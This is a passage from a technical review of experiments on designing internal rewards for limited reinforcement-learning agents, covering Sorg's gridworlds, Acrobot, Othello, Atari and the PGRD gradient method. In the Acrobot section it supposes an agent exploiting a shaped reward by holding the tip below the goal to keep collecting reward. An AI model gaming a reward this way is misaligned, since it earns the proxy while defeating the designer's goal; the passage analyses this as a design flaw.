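Potential-based shaping is poorly suited to this kind of practice. An animal that opens a box and waits for it to close ends up where it began, so its shaping rewards cancel out. Once the Q-values reflect this, the animal has no reason to continue. Singh, Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that a shaping reward's influence would have to last until the food appeared, but learning removes it.

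The practice helps only because food later appears in the boxes in every life, and the search selected the reward using such lives. In a world where the boxes stayed empty, the same reward would make the animal waste its time. The internal reward encodes what all the lives have in common, but each animal must still learn where its boxes are.

### The same argument about people

Economists had already made a similar argument about human preferences. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why evolution would give people motives that look irrational. Their main example is that people's satisfaction often depends on tempting options they did not choose.

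In a passage quoted by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a person who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best by caring only about the expected number of descendants. Nobody is born with that understanding, so it helps people's evolutionary fitness to value intermediate steps such as eating. Sorg gives the example that many people still fear a snake after being told it is harmless. People can't always tell snakes apart, and a wrong guess can be fatal, so a general fear of snakes makes up for this limited ability.

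This agrees with Sorg's ordering of agents, in which an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. The limit here is on information, whereas Sorg more often considers limits on computation. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, consider another oddity, that people choose as if outcomes will please them more than they do, and treat it as a possible solution to a design problem. In their model, adjusting people's satisfaction to their past experience has an evolutionary benefit, but people who foresee the adjustment have distorted incentives when they choose between present and future. Separating the utility that drives choices from the utility people experience reduces this conflict.

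Such models show that an odd preference could be good design, but it would take separate evidence to show that natural selection produced a particular preference for this reason.

### Fish or bait

Sorg built the Fish-or-Bait world to test how the best reward depends on the time a learner has. It is another 6 × 6 grid with walls, with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The agent can eat a worm on the spot for a task reward of 0.04. A fish gives 1, but the agent must first pick up a worm and carry it around the walls to the fish without eating it. It can carry only one worm at a time, so every fish requires a new trip.

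The agent is a Q-learner with a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. It starts with a table of zeros and takes a random action 10% of the time. It observes everything that matters, so time is its main limit. Sorg searched separately for the best reward for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000. Each reward assigned one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm, and one to all other steps. This is the search over about 59,000 combinations mentioned earlier.

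The rival was the task reward plus the best constant, which Sorg also chose separately for each lifetime. The internal reward won at every lifetime. Its form changed twice:

| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | slightly positive | zero |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | strongly negative | strongly positive |

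The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so in a shorter life the reward for fish is irrelevant. In the middle range of lifetimes, the agent could learn to fish but would die before it earned as much as it would have by eating worms. A worm-eater earns up to 0.04 per step, or about 1,000 in 25,000 steps. To match that total by step 25,000, an agent that starts fishing at step 12,000 has to earn about 0.08 per step, which is a fish every 13 steps. The designer ranks fish above worms, but the best reward in this range punishes the agent for eating fish so that it keeps eating worms.

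Fishing is worthwhile when the agent's lifetime is 26,000 steps or more. At these lifetimes, the internal reward punishes the agent for eating worms, which stops it from settling in the worm corner or eating its bait on the way. With the best shifted task reward, the agent switched to fishing only at lifetimes of 40,000 steps. At longer lifetimes, the internal reward kept a roughly constant lead, equivalent to 450 fish.

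The reversed ranking is the most striking result, but it contributes little to the gain. At lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the internal reward led by only a small margin. It was also chosen for having the highest of 59,000 noisy averages, which can slightly inflate its lead, so the small leads are less reliable than the large ones. The large leads came at longer lifetimes, where the internal reward ranked fish above worms, as the designer does, but exaggerated the difference.

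Guidance towards the designer's own goal may therefore explain most of the benefit. A potential that is higher while the agent carries a worm would also discourage it from eating the bait, because eating would lower the potential. The alternative Sorg tested allowed only constant potentials, so the experiment can't rule out this explanation.

The agent's other settings also affect the result. Sorg found that the switch to fishing came at longer lifetimes when the agent took more random actions, because the agent sometimes eats its bait by accident. With six actions and 10% random actions, the chance of eating the bait by accident is 1 in 60 per step, or about 15% over a ten-step trip. With 50% random actions, the chance over the trip rises to about 58%. So the best reward for one agent can be wrong for another with the same lifetime and task.

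### Planning depths from zero to nine

The limit in Fish-or-Bait would eventually disappear if the agent ran long enough. Sorg and colleagues then studied limits that remain however long the agent runs. Four of their five experiments from 2010 use a planner that learns its model by counting.

The foraging world for the first experiment has nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors that connect at their left ends. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The agent sees its own position and the worm's. The task reward is 1 for each worm eaten, and the designer cares about the long-run average number of worms eaten per step.

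The longest look-ahead that any position requires is eight steps. An agent that always takes the shortest route eats a worm every 6.3 steps on average, while an agent that acts at random eats a worm about every 167 steps. A planner that looks three steps ahead does well when the worm is within that distance. When the worm is farther away, all its plans score zero, so it moves at random until it gets close enough.

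The internal reward was a weighted sum of two features. One is the reward for eating, and the other is

φ(s, a) = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. An action the agent took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it hasn't taken for 100 steps scores 0.99. When the worm is out of range, this recency bonus sends the agent down the corridor it has neglected longest. The agent searches systematically, and once the worm comes within its planning depth, the reward for eating takes over.

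For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by running the agent for 10,000 steps per candidate. Only the ratio and signs of the two weights matter, because doubling both doesn't change the planner's choices. They then evaluated the best weights and the task reward over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. The internal reward did at least as well as the task reward at every depth. The two tied at depths 0, 8 and 9, and all the gains came at depths 1 to 7.

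Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits and environments. The altered reward should help an agent only if it is capable enough to pursue that reward and limited enough to do badly with the original one. The Fish-or-Bait results partly fit this. The altered reward's lead was small for short lives and stayed at about 450 for long ones, so it shrank only as a share of the total. Only the depth experiment covered both ends of the range of agent ability.

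As the proof for exact planners implies, this gain doesn't show that the planner needed a different goal. The agent can see where the worm is, but the recency bonus doesn't use this information and makes the agent search corridor by corridor. A potential based on the distance to the worm would lead even a planner that looks one step ahead straight to it, but Sorg and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison. The advantage of the recency bonus is that the designer can write it without knowing the world's layout or where worms appear.

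### A worm the agent cannot see

In the second experiment, the agent sees the worm only when they are on the same square. The agent can now plan without a depth limit, but its model treats the current observation as the full state, so the agent doesn't remember which corridors it has checked.

An agent given the task reward eats almost nothing in this world. Sorg and colleagues measured 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Suppose the agent has eaten at the end of the top corridor. The next worm is in another corridor, but the model records only that the agent has sometimes found food at the top, so the agent keeps going back there. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of finding a worm there, but never to zero, and the agent assigns zero chance to any corridor where it hasn't yet eaten.

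With the recency bonus, the same agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, or about one every 13 steps. The best weights were 0.989 for recency and 0.147 for eating. The bonus has to be large because it must outweigh the model's false prediction of food nearby. It also has to be permanent, because this agent never learns to predict the worm and so needs to keep searching for as long as it lives. The exploration bonuses in the proofs about limited experience, by contrast, fade as the agent learns.

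Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran the same comparison over lifetimes of 10,000 steps and counted about 409 worms with the best reward and one with the task reward. The best reward therefore yielded 0.041 worms per step, about half its rate in the longer test, although the weights were the same. The agent may need thousands of steps to reach its full rate.

The agent plans fully in a wrong model, so no potential over its observations could have produced this gain. This experiment is therefore better evidence than the planning-depth experiment that an agent can benefit from a different goal.

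However, the size of the gain depends on a very weak baseline. An agent that acted at random ate 0.0060 worms per step, about 700 times as many as the agent with the task reward. The agent with the best internal reward ate 12 times as many as the random agent. The planner with the task reward gets stuck because it always takes the action that looks best and tries others only to break ties. Some random exploration might have freed it, but Sorg and colleagues report no such test.

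The other remedy is to give the agent memory. An agent that remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal, and plans with this information, ate 0.1153 worms per step. An agent with the internal reward eats about 65% as many. Memory would require few resources here, because three corridors allow at most eight combinations of checked and unchecked ends. With 30 possible hiding places, there would be about a billion combinations, and a recency bonus would become much more attractive.

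### Places the agent cannot predict

In the third and fourth experiments, the agent has a model that is accurate almost everywhere. In the Dark Room world, worms appear alternately in the top-right and bottom-right corners, with a dark room of two squares in between. The agent can't tell these two squares apart, so its records mix departures from both, and it expects that if it enters the room on one side, it will sometimes come out on the other. With the task reward, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side, although a longer route around the room would have taken it to the worm.

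Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for places where the model keeps making mistakes. After each step, the agent compares what happened with the probability its model gave to that outcome, and it keeps a running average of the difference:

ρ ← ρ + 0.1(δ − ρ)

Here δ is 1 minus the predicted probability for the outcome that occurred, and the negative of the predicted probability for each outcome that didn't. The feature is the average of ρ² over the three things the agent predicts, which are its own location, its hunger and the worm's location.

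Averaging the prediction errors distinguishes a bad model from a random world. Movement in these experiments fails with a probability of 0.1. If the model correctly gives success a probability of 0.9, the error is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, which averages to zero. In the dark room, suppose the model gives each side a probability of 0.5 but the agent always comes out on the side where it went in. The error for that side is then +0.5 every time, so ρ rises towards 0.5 and the penalty remains as long as the model keeps making this prediction.

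An agent that avoided everything it couldn't predict would never learn its way around. The internal reward therefore includes a third feature, a novelty bonus that falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action. The best weights in the Dark Room were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. The penalty for model error keeps the agent out of the dark room.

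The Windy world poses a different problem for the same agent. A fan in one square blows away from the worm and pushes the agent back 95% of the time. In the agent's model, the effect of a move doesn't depend on where the worm is, so the model averages over winds from both directions. With the task reward, the agent tries to force its way past the fan, although walking around would be quicker.

| Worms per step | Unseen worm | Dark Room | Windy |
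|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Task reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent for the unseen worm is the one with memory. For the other two worlds, it is the best agent that avoids the trap, and the agent with the internal reward comes within 3% of it in both. A Dark Room agent that could work out which dark square it was in would probably go through the room and do better than the reference, but Sorg and colleagues didn't build one.

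The rewards also carried over from one world to the other, so the result doesn't depend on weights that fit a single maze. The reward from the Dark Room scored 0.0782 in the Windy world, and the reward from the Windy world scored 0.0896 in the Dark Room. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave 0.0896 and 0.0801.

But both worlds offer a safe detour around a small trap, and a penalty for model error can steer the agent onto it. If the only path to the worm led through the dark room, the same penalty could keep the agent from eating. Sorg and colleagues designed the traps and the features together, to expose a limit and then make up for it. Their results show that such cases exist, but not how often a designer would meet one.

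The experiments also don't separate the effects of the penalty and the novelty bonus. The agent with the task reward had neither, and the margin of error on its Dark Room score was about 30 times the winner's. This suggests that it got stuck in some trials and escaped in others. Testing an agent with the task reward plus only the novelty bonus would have shown how much of the gain came from better early exploration.

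As with the unseen worm, a better model could have helped, but a potential couldn't. In the Dark Room, the agent would need to remember where it entered. In the Windy world, its model would need to let the effect of a move depend on the worm's position, a small change that a designer who knew about the fan would probably make. The penalty is more useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance where the model will fail.

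### A better reward or better settings

The fifth experiment uses Acrobot, a standard benchmark that Sorg and colleagues didn't design. Two connected rods hang from a fixed joint. The agent can apply a turning force only at the joint between the rods, and has to swing the free tip up to one rod's length above the fixed joint. The task reward is −1 per step, and the designer counts the total steps over 50 episodes.

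The agent is a Q-learner. The angles and speeds vary continuously, so it can't keep a separate table entry for each state. It divides each dimension into k bins in 48 overlapping layers and adds up the layers' estimates. With few bins, it generalises quickly but confuses states that need different actions. Adding bins lets it distinguish more states but gives it more to learn. Sorg and colleagues varied k from 2 to 12.

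The internal reward was a constant plus a weight times the height h of the tip, which ranges from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best reward found was about −0.1 + h for every k. It gives the agent feedback on the tip's height at every step, while the task reward is the same for every step of an unsuccessful swing.

This reward reduced the number of steps for every k except 2, where the agent's estimates were too coarse to use the information about height. The gain persists at the finest resolution because a Q-learner with more bins is still bounded. The gain is much smaller than in the foraging worlds. All the totals on the graph lie between 14,000 and 19,000 steps, so the improvement is at most about a quarter.

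A more skilful agent could exploit this reward by delaying the goal. The reward is positive above a height of 0.1, the episode ends when the tip reaches the goal, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. An agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore earn more the longer it avoided finishing. The learner in the experiment evidently didn't do this.

Acrobot is the only one of the five experiments that compares changing the reward with changing another setting (k) that has no obvious best value. From many starting values of k, switching to the best internal reward helped more than keeping the task reward and switching to the best k. This supports the stronger claim that the best agent with a chosen reward can beat the best agent with the task reward within the same limits. The support is limited because Sorg and colleagues kept the learning rate and the initial Q-values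 fixed.

Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the agent with the task reward would give a more accurate estimate of the real gain. Singh and colleagues make a stronger comparison in their two evolutionary worlds because they chose the learning rate and the rate of random action separately for each reward.

*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls the existing results "weak mitigation" of limited resources. These results show that a better reward exists for the limited agent, but they don't count the computation used to find it against the agent's resources.

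## Experiments against the best potential-based reward

None of the small-world experiments compared the altered reward with a well-chosen potential. Sorg made this comparison with Sparse Sampling and UCT. These planners make errors inside the search tree that a potential may be unable to offset. For them, a potential has the same effect as a leaf value, so the comparison also covers leaf values.

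### A maze full of pits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) published the first tests in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. Their Marble Maze is a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits. The agent starts in one corner and earns a task reward of 1 whenever it reaches the opposite corner, which sends it back to the start. A pit also sends it back, but without a reward. Each move fails with probability 0.2, and the agent then moves to one side or the other with equal probability. Every trial used a new random maze in which the goal was reachable.

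The general reward was a table with one number for each combination of state, action and next state, and the potential was a table with one number for each state. Both started out equivalent to the task reward, and the same gradient method adjusted them as the agent ran, in whichever direction seemed to raise the task reward. Sorg and colleagues also tried two other sets of leaf values, one that the agent learned from the task reward with Sarsa and one made up of the exact optimal values.

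Sparse Sampling used two samples per action. At every planning depth from 1 to 4, the agent earned more with the general reward than with either set of learned leaf values, and its behaviour with the general reward was close to optimal. Sorg concludes that general rewards can also beat the exact optimal values.

The pits show how this is possible. A move alongside a pit has a 0.1 probability of ending in it. With two samples, the planner misses the pit 81% of the time and rates the move as safe. A low potential on the pit doesn't help in those cases, because no sample lands there. A general reward can penalise the move itself, wherever the samples land.

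Searching deeper made the leaf values less useful. With the task reward alone, a deeper search did better because it could find the goal from further away. But with the exact optimal values, a planner that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three steps ahead, because the extra steps only gave the planner more chances to choose a move whose samples happened to miss a pit.

For UCT, Sorg and colleagues removed the random slips, which left the limited depth and the influence of bad early simulations as the sources of error. The planner simulated 100 paths per decision, at depths from 1 to 15. General rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth. Both the exact optimal values and the leaf values from the gradient method worked better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5, the gradient method's leaf values beat the exact optimal values, which do not correct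 for the planner's errors.

UCT's first simulated paths are close to random, and a random 15-step path in such a maze will usually fall into a pit. The path then continues from the start, so its leaf value depends on where it ends up after that and gives little indication of whether the first move was good.

### What the maze leaves unsettled

The table for the general reward has 2,500 entries and the table for the potential has 25. Most of the 2,500 describe jumps that can't happen, but the larger table can still store a policy, which the smaller one cannot. Sorg points out elsewhere in the thesis that a designer can give a reward of 0 for the action a policy picks and −1 for any other. An exact planner then follows that policy at any depth of one or more, whatever its model predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether the general reward in the maze corrected the planner's errors or stored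 the right moves, so that planning contributed little.

The general reward could also change how UCT explores. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the simulations as dividing the weight of UCT's exploration bonus by ten. The general table can rescale the task reward this way, but a potential can't. Sorg and colleagues fixed the weight at 1, so a designer might have achieved some of the gain by keeping the task reward and tuning the weight.

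There is also evidence that the gradient method didn't find the best potential. With Sparse Sampling, its leaf values did worse than those from Sarsa, although both were tables over the same states. Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that the method generally stops at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a large one might. This could have held back the general rewards too, but they were already close to optimal. The measured gap may therefore overstate their advantage over the best potential.

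### The same 64 features in Othello

Othello allows a fairer comparison because both kinds of reward can use the same features. Two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flipping lines of each other's pieces. The player with more pieces at the end wins. The game has about 10²⁸ positions, too many for Sorg to compute the optimal values. The task reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, with no discounting.

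Sorg gave each square a weight. The score B(s) of a position is the total weight of the squares the agent holds minus the total weight of those its opponent holds. With R₀ for the task reward, the two internal rewards are

general: R₀ + B(s′)

potential-based: R₀ + B(s′) − B(s)

The potential-based reward and the general reward each have 64 adjustable weights. Over a simulated path of 16 moves, the potential-based reward adds the score of the last position minus the score of the first, while the general reward adds the scores of all 16 positions the path reaches. Neither has a separate entry for each action in each position, so the general reward can't store the right move for each position, as it could in the maze.

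The agent played black and used UCT with 100 simulated paths per move. White used the same planner at the same planning depth, with its reward fixed to the task reward. Sorg adjusted black's rewards over 50,000 games. He also tested leaf values that Sarsa learned during these games, and a set learned from a million games of self-play between agents that didn't plan.

At depth 2, the general reward did no better than the leaf values. At depth 16, it clearly beat all of them. At depth 32, it was ahead at the end of training, but only because the Sarsa leaf values had deteriorated after about 15,000 games. At their best, the Sarsa leaf values were statistically indistinguishable from the best general reward. Sorg suspects that they deteriorated because Sarsa estimates the true values of positions without accounting for how the planner will use them.

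Depth may have mattered because the planner picks most of the later moves in a simulation at random. It adds at most one new position to its tree per simulated path, and beyond the stored positions it moves randomly. If each player has about ten legal moves, there are 100 possible sequences of just two moves, so the tree can't cover many of the later ones. A leaf value at depth 16 is therefore computed from a position reached mostly by random play. The general reward also counts the positions just after the first few moves, where the planner's choice still has a clear effect. At depth 32, it counts about twice as many random positions, which obscure this effect. Sorg also attributes the lost advantage to having too few paths for such a long look-ahead, and expects the advantage to return with more paths.

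On this explanation, the general reward helps because it makes the planner evaluate positions at every depth, not only the last. A designer could build that into the planner and keep the task reward.

A designer who uses leaf values could also search less deeply. To compare agents that search to different depths, Sorg had them play the same depth-2 opponent. The depth-2 agent with leaf values from self-play scored 0.88 per game. The depth-16 agent with the general reward scored about 0.94, so it lost about half as many points.

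This match is a weak test for two reasons. The opponent sees no reward until the last two moves of the game, so it plays at random until then. And 100 paths of 16 moves take 1,600 simulated moves per decision, compared with 200 for the shallow agent. With the same number of simulated moves, the shallow agent could have tried 800 paths.

The fixed opponents also limit what the result shows. Sorg tuned the general reward in games against a single opponent, so it may have been fitted to that opponent's habits, while the self-play values could not have been. The score of 0.94 shows that the reward carried over to a different opponent, though not to a strong one.

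### A larger test without the right rival

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to 25 Atari games. A neural network learned to compute, from the screen image, a bonus to add to UCT's reward for each action. The bonus improved the score significantly in 18 games. Because computing it raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, Guo and colleagues also tested UCT with the task reward alone and enough extra time to search twice as deep or simulate twice as many paths. UCT with the bonus still beat the better of these two in 15 of the 18 games. In Q*Bert, it scored 47,599, compared with 6,444 for the deeper search. In Asterix, it scored 60,353, compared with 99,728 for the deeper search.

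This is good evidence that a learned reward can be worth its computing time, but Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with learned leaf values or potentials. In Q*Bert, their network learned to penalise moves that would make the character fall off the pyramid, long before the game registers the lost life. A leaf value that is higher while the character is still on the pyramid would also discourage those moves.

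### Learners with the same bonus in both forms

Later experiments with agents that learn without planning compared using the same function as a direct bonus and as a potential. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021), a simulated robot has to push a box across a table to a target. The function is based on a rough plan and rises as the robot progresses along the planned path. After about 300 episodes, some agents given the function as a direct bonus succeeded consistently, but none did with it as a potential or with the task reward alone.

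Schubert and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to walk right to a flag and then grab it. Suppose its current policy always walks right and never grabs. A direct bonus for being at the flag makes walking right look valuable. With a potential, later losses cancel the reward for reaching the flag, so left and right look equally good once the Q-values reflect the whole path.

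The direct bonus has a weaker guarantee than the potential. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for every step in the target region, and the altered reward never exceeds Δ outside it. An agent that starts earning the 1 at step t₀ and stays there collects at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1 − γ), while one that stays away forever collects at most Δ/(1 − γ). Going to the target is therefore better whenever

γ^(t₀−1) > Δ

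With Δ = 0.5 and t₀ = 101, the discount must exceed about 0.993. The agent may not take the best route under the task reward, but it ends up in the same region. This may be enough for the designer of a robot that only has to deliver a box.

The robot experiment supports Sorg's claim that rewards along the way can matter, but it tested a particular potential, not the best one. A constant shift, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, or a temporarily lower discount, as in Cheng and colleagues' method, might have made that potential a stronger baseline.

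*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proposes ways to convert any exploration bonus into an extended potential-based form, and claims that the converted bonus keeps the benefits of the original. In tests by Forbes and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge, however, conversions of this kind did worse than the original bonus.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found no such advantage for the direct form in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They used PPO to train a simulated two-legged robot to run. The task reward mainly measured how well the robot matched a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for effort and jerky movement. They added three terms, either as direct bonuses or as potentials, to encourage an upright body, a certain body height and a regular position of the leg joints.

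Over ten runs each, all the agents reached similar task rewards, including those trained on the task reward alone. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, while the direct version finished slightly below the agents trained on the task reward alone. The direct bonus also influenced the final behaviour more. With it, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the bonus's target of 0.60, compared with 0.639 metres with the potential.

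The methods differed most clearly in how carefully the designer had to choose the weights. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based version's performance changed little, but large direct bonuses made the robot neglect the task. A strong bonus for staying upright did the most harm because a running robot has to lean and sway.

Strictly speaking, their potential-based version lacks the usual guarantee. Training was unstable with the discount in the shaping formula, so they left it out. The result differs from proper shaping by a small direct bonus:

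Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The experiments use a discount of 0.99, so the last term is 1% of the potential. They therefore compare a large direct bonus with a much smaller one combined with a true potential.

The two robot experiments also differ in how much help the agents needed. The running robot received informative task rewards throughout training and learned to run without the additional terms, so there was little room for a different goal to help. The box-pushing agents received a reward only at the target, and none learned to reach it consistently from that reward alone.

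## Experiments that learn the reward while the agent acts

A search over rewards can use far more experience than the agent it is meant to help. In the Fish-or-Bait world, testing each of the 59,000 candidate rewards for one agent lifetime of 50,000 steps takes about three billion steps.

A second objection is that a rich enough reward can store a whole policy, as the table in the marble maze could. Finding such a reward amounts to finding the policy, so the designer might as well have searched for the policy directly.

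### Replies to the two objections

The designer can use the reward found by one search in many agents. Bratman and colleagues note that a large search may still be worthwhile if the designer uses the resulting reward for long enough. The Fish-or-Bait search is equivalent to one extra life per agent when divided among 59,000 agents, and about 1% of a life per agent when divided among six million. This works only if the later agents have the same limits and face the same kind of task.

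Sorg concedes that his thesis shows a benefit only "if one ignores the expense of finding the solution". He leaves open whether the same computation would help more in the agent or in a search over its other settings. He also leaves out the computation needed to calculate the reward at each step. A reward that depends on the agent's whole history could need a lot of memory, and in the extreme case a designer could move all of the agent's computation into its reward.

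Sorg accepts that a reward can encode any policy, and counts this in favour of reward design. A designer who considers only agents that maximise some reward therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. She can also decide how much to leave to the agent. Most useful rewards lie between a reward of 1 at a goal, which leaves the whole route to the planner, and a reward that stores a policy, which specifies every move.

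An agent that works out its own route changes that route when its model of the world changes. A bonus for corridors it hasn't visited lately makes sense in a maze with three corridors or thirty, but a stored list of turns fits only one maze. However, a reward affects behaviour only through planning or learning, which takes time, whereas a stored policy works immediately.

A reward has an advantage over a policy only if planning adds something useful. An experimenter can test this by giving the same adjustable numbers to two agents. One plans with them as rewards, and the other uses them directly as preferences among actions.

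### Following the gradient through the planner

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), a method that makes this comparison possible and also learns the reward within a single agent lifetime. Sorg later adapted PGRD to Sparse Sampling and UCT for the marble maze and Othello.

The internal reward is a weighted sum of features, β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + …, and PGRD learns the weights β. A feature can depend on the agent's observation, its action and anything it has recorded about its past. At each step, the agent plans H steps ahead with its current reward and gets a score Q(a) for each action. It then picks action a with a probability proportional to

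e^(τQ(a))

This is the softmax rule. The experiments used τ = 100, so an action that scores 0.01 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. An agent that always took the best-scoring action would give PGRD no gradient to follow, because a small change in the weights would usually leave the agent's choice unchanged.

The agent also needs to know how each weight affects each score. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the effect of a weight on Q(a) is the discounted total of its feature along the best plan that starts with a. The planner can add up these totals while it adds up the rewards. Call the list of totals ∇Q(a). After choosing a, the agent compares its totals with the average over all actions b, weighted by their probabilities μ(b), and adds the difference to a running record z:

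z ← ξz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)]

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, makes older choices fade. The agent then looks at the task reward r it has just received and adjusts the weights:

β ← β + αrz

Suppose the agent is at a fork, and the only feature measures how long ago it last visited a square. The weight on this feature is still zero, so both directions are equally likely. The best plan to the left would collect a feature total of 1.8 and the best plan to the right 0.6, for an average of 1.2. The agent goes left, which adds 100 × (1.8 − 1.2) = 60 to the record. Three steps later it eats a worm worth 1. With ξ = 0.9, the 60 has decayed to about 44, and with a learning rate of 0.0003 this choice raises the weight by 0.013, making the agent slightly more inclined to go where it hasn't been for a while.

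If the agent finds no worm, r is zero and the weights don't change. PGRD therefore depends on luck for its first successes, like any learner with a rare reward. Sorg acknowledges that PGRD explores more or less at random when the goal is beyond the planning depth. He points out that PGRD is itself a limited learner that pursues the task reward, and asks whether it would benefit from an altered one.

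Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum. The proof assumes a fixed model, learning rates that shrink over time, and a small pull of the weights towards zero. The experiments used a constant learning rate and no such pull, and in two of the four the agent was still learning its model. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and the evidence that PGRD works there comes from their results.

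### What planning adds

At a planning depth of 1, the score of an action is just its immediate internal reward. The agent does not use its model, and its "rewards" are simply preferences among actions. PGRD then becomes OLPOMDP, a policy gradient method that Bartlett and Baxter published in 2000. Comparing depth 1 with greater depths therefore tests whether the designer gains anything by learning a reward instead of a policy.

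Greater depth doesn't restrict what the agent can learn to do. Let C(o, a) be the preferences of a depth-1 agent for action a after observation o. An agent that plans without a depth limit in a model T will act in the same way if its reward is

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, a′)

This holds even if the model is wrong, because the second term subtracts whatever the planner adds for the future. The reward needs a separate entry for each observation and action.

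Sorg and colleagues first tested PGRD in a version of the foraging world. The agent could see the worm and learned its model by counting. Looking seven steps ahead was enough for optimal behaviour. The reward used either a table of 324 weights, one for each combination of observation and action, or four features, two of which measured how recently the agent had visited a location or taken an action there.

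With the table, agents at every depth approached the best possible rate of eating within 5,000 steps. Given equal experience, deeper planners ate more. At depth 7, learning a reward did not help, because the agent with the task reward already did as well as any other. At smaller depths, agents that learned their rewards clearly outperformed those that kept the task reward.

This answers part of the second objection. The depth-1 agent adjusted the same 324 numbers and also found a good policy, but it took longer. The deeper agents started with an advantage because they could already find nearby worms using the task reward and a learned model. A policy learner could also have practised on experience simulated by that model, but Sorg and colleagues didn't include one that did.

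With the four features, agents at depths 4 to 6 learned even faster than with the table, while those at depths 1 to 3 levelled off below the optimum. The depth-1 agent did badly, but the features put it at a disadvantage, because the recency of a location depends on where the agent is now, so it adds the same amount to every action and can't affect the agent's choice. Only an agent that looks ahead can use it to compare destinations. A designer who wanted to learn a policy directly would have used the recency of the neighbouring squares instead.

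The agents with the task reward had the same planner, softmax rule and number of steps, but the tuning was less even. Sorg and colleagues chose α and ξ separately for each depth, in runs that don't count towards the 5,000 steps. The agent with the task reward doesn't use either setting, but they also kept its discount and τ fixed. PGRD still needs a search by trial to set α and ξ, but that search covers two numbers instead of 324.

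### When the model is wrong

In the second experiment, the agent had a fixed model of the foraging world that left out the walls between the corridors. The reward was again a table, so some set of weights could make up for the error at any planning depth. Agents at all depths eventually reached the best possible rate, but they took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The depth-1 agent, which ignores the model, learned fastest, and deeper planning made learning slower.

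The second objection is right here. The deeper agents had to learn rewards that cancelled their planner's mistakes, while a direct policy search did not have to.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much better the altered reward did than the task reward. Agents that started from the task reward explored so poorly that Sorg and colleagues used random starting weights close to zero instead. The agents with learning switched off therefore appear to have pursued these random rewards. Sorg and colleagues say that the task reward would have done poorly too, but they give no figures for it.

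The third experiment brought back the unseen worm, and the agent again planned as if it saw everything. With the task reward, planning beyond depth 1 made the agent worse. With the recency features, PGRD improved the agents at all depths, slightly at depth 1 and much more at greater depths. Planning and a learned reward together helped here because the model was wrong only about the worm. It still described the corridors correctly, so the agent could use it to reach neglected places. The depth-1 agent had the same handicap as before, which exaggerates the benefit of planning. With the table, which contained no information about the past, all the agents did poorly.

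The last test used Acrobot, a task with two hanging rods, and the agents had a correct model. Swinging the tip up takes far more than seven steps, so the depth-7 agent did no better than the depth-1 agent with the task reward. When the agents instead learned reward weights for the rods' angles, speeds and height, both improved over 50,000 steps, and the depth-7 agent finished ahead.

This graph's scale ends at 0.0025 successes per step, or one swing every 400 steps. In Sorg's earlier Acrobot experiment, Q-learning agents, including those with the task reward, averaged at most 380 steps per swing over their first 50 swings. The two experiments may differ in detail, but there is no sign that PGRD made this planner better than an ordinary learner without a model. The comparison also leaves out computing time, and with three actions, a depth-7 planner considers 2,187 sequences for each move.

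### The same computing time

Bratman and colleagues asked whether a designer with a fixed amount of computing time per decision should use some of it to learn a reward. They called a positive answer "strong mitigation". Under each time limit, they compared the best agent that learns its reward with the best planner that uses the task reward. The planner can use all of its time to look further ahead or simulate more paths.

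Their design nests one agent inside another. The inner agent plans with its current internal reward. The outer agent, which they call the critic, chooses that reward and is judged by the task reward. The critic can be PGRD or a multi-armed bandit algorithm that tries out a fixed list of rewards.

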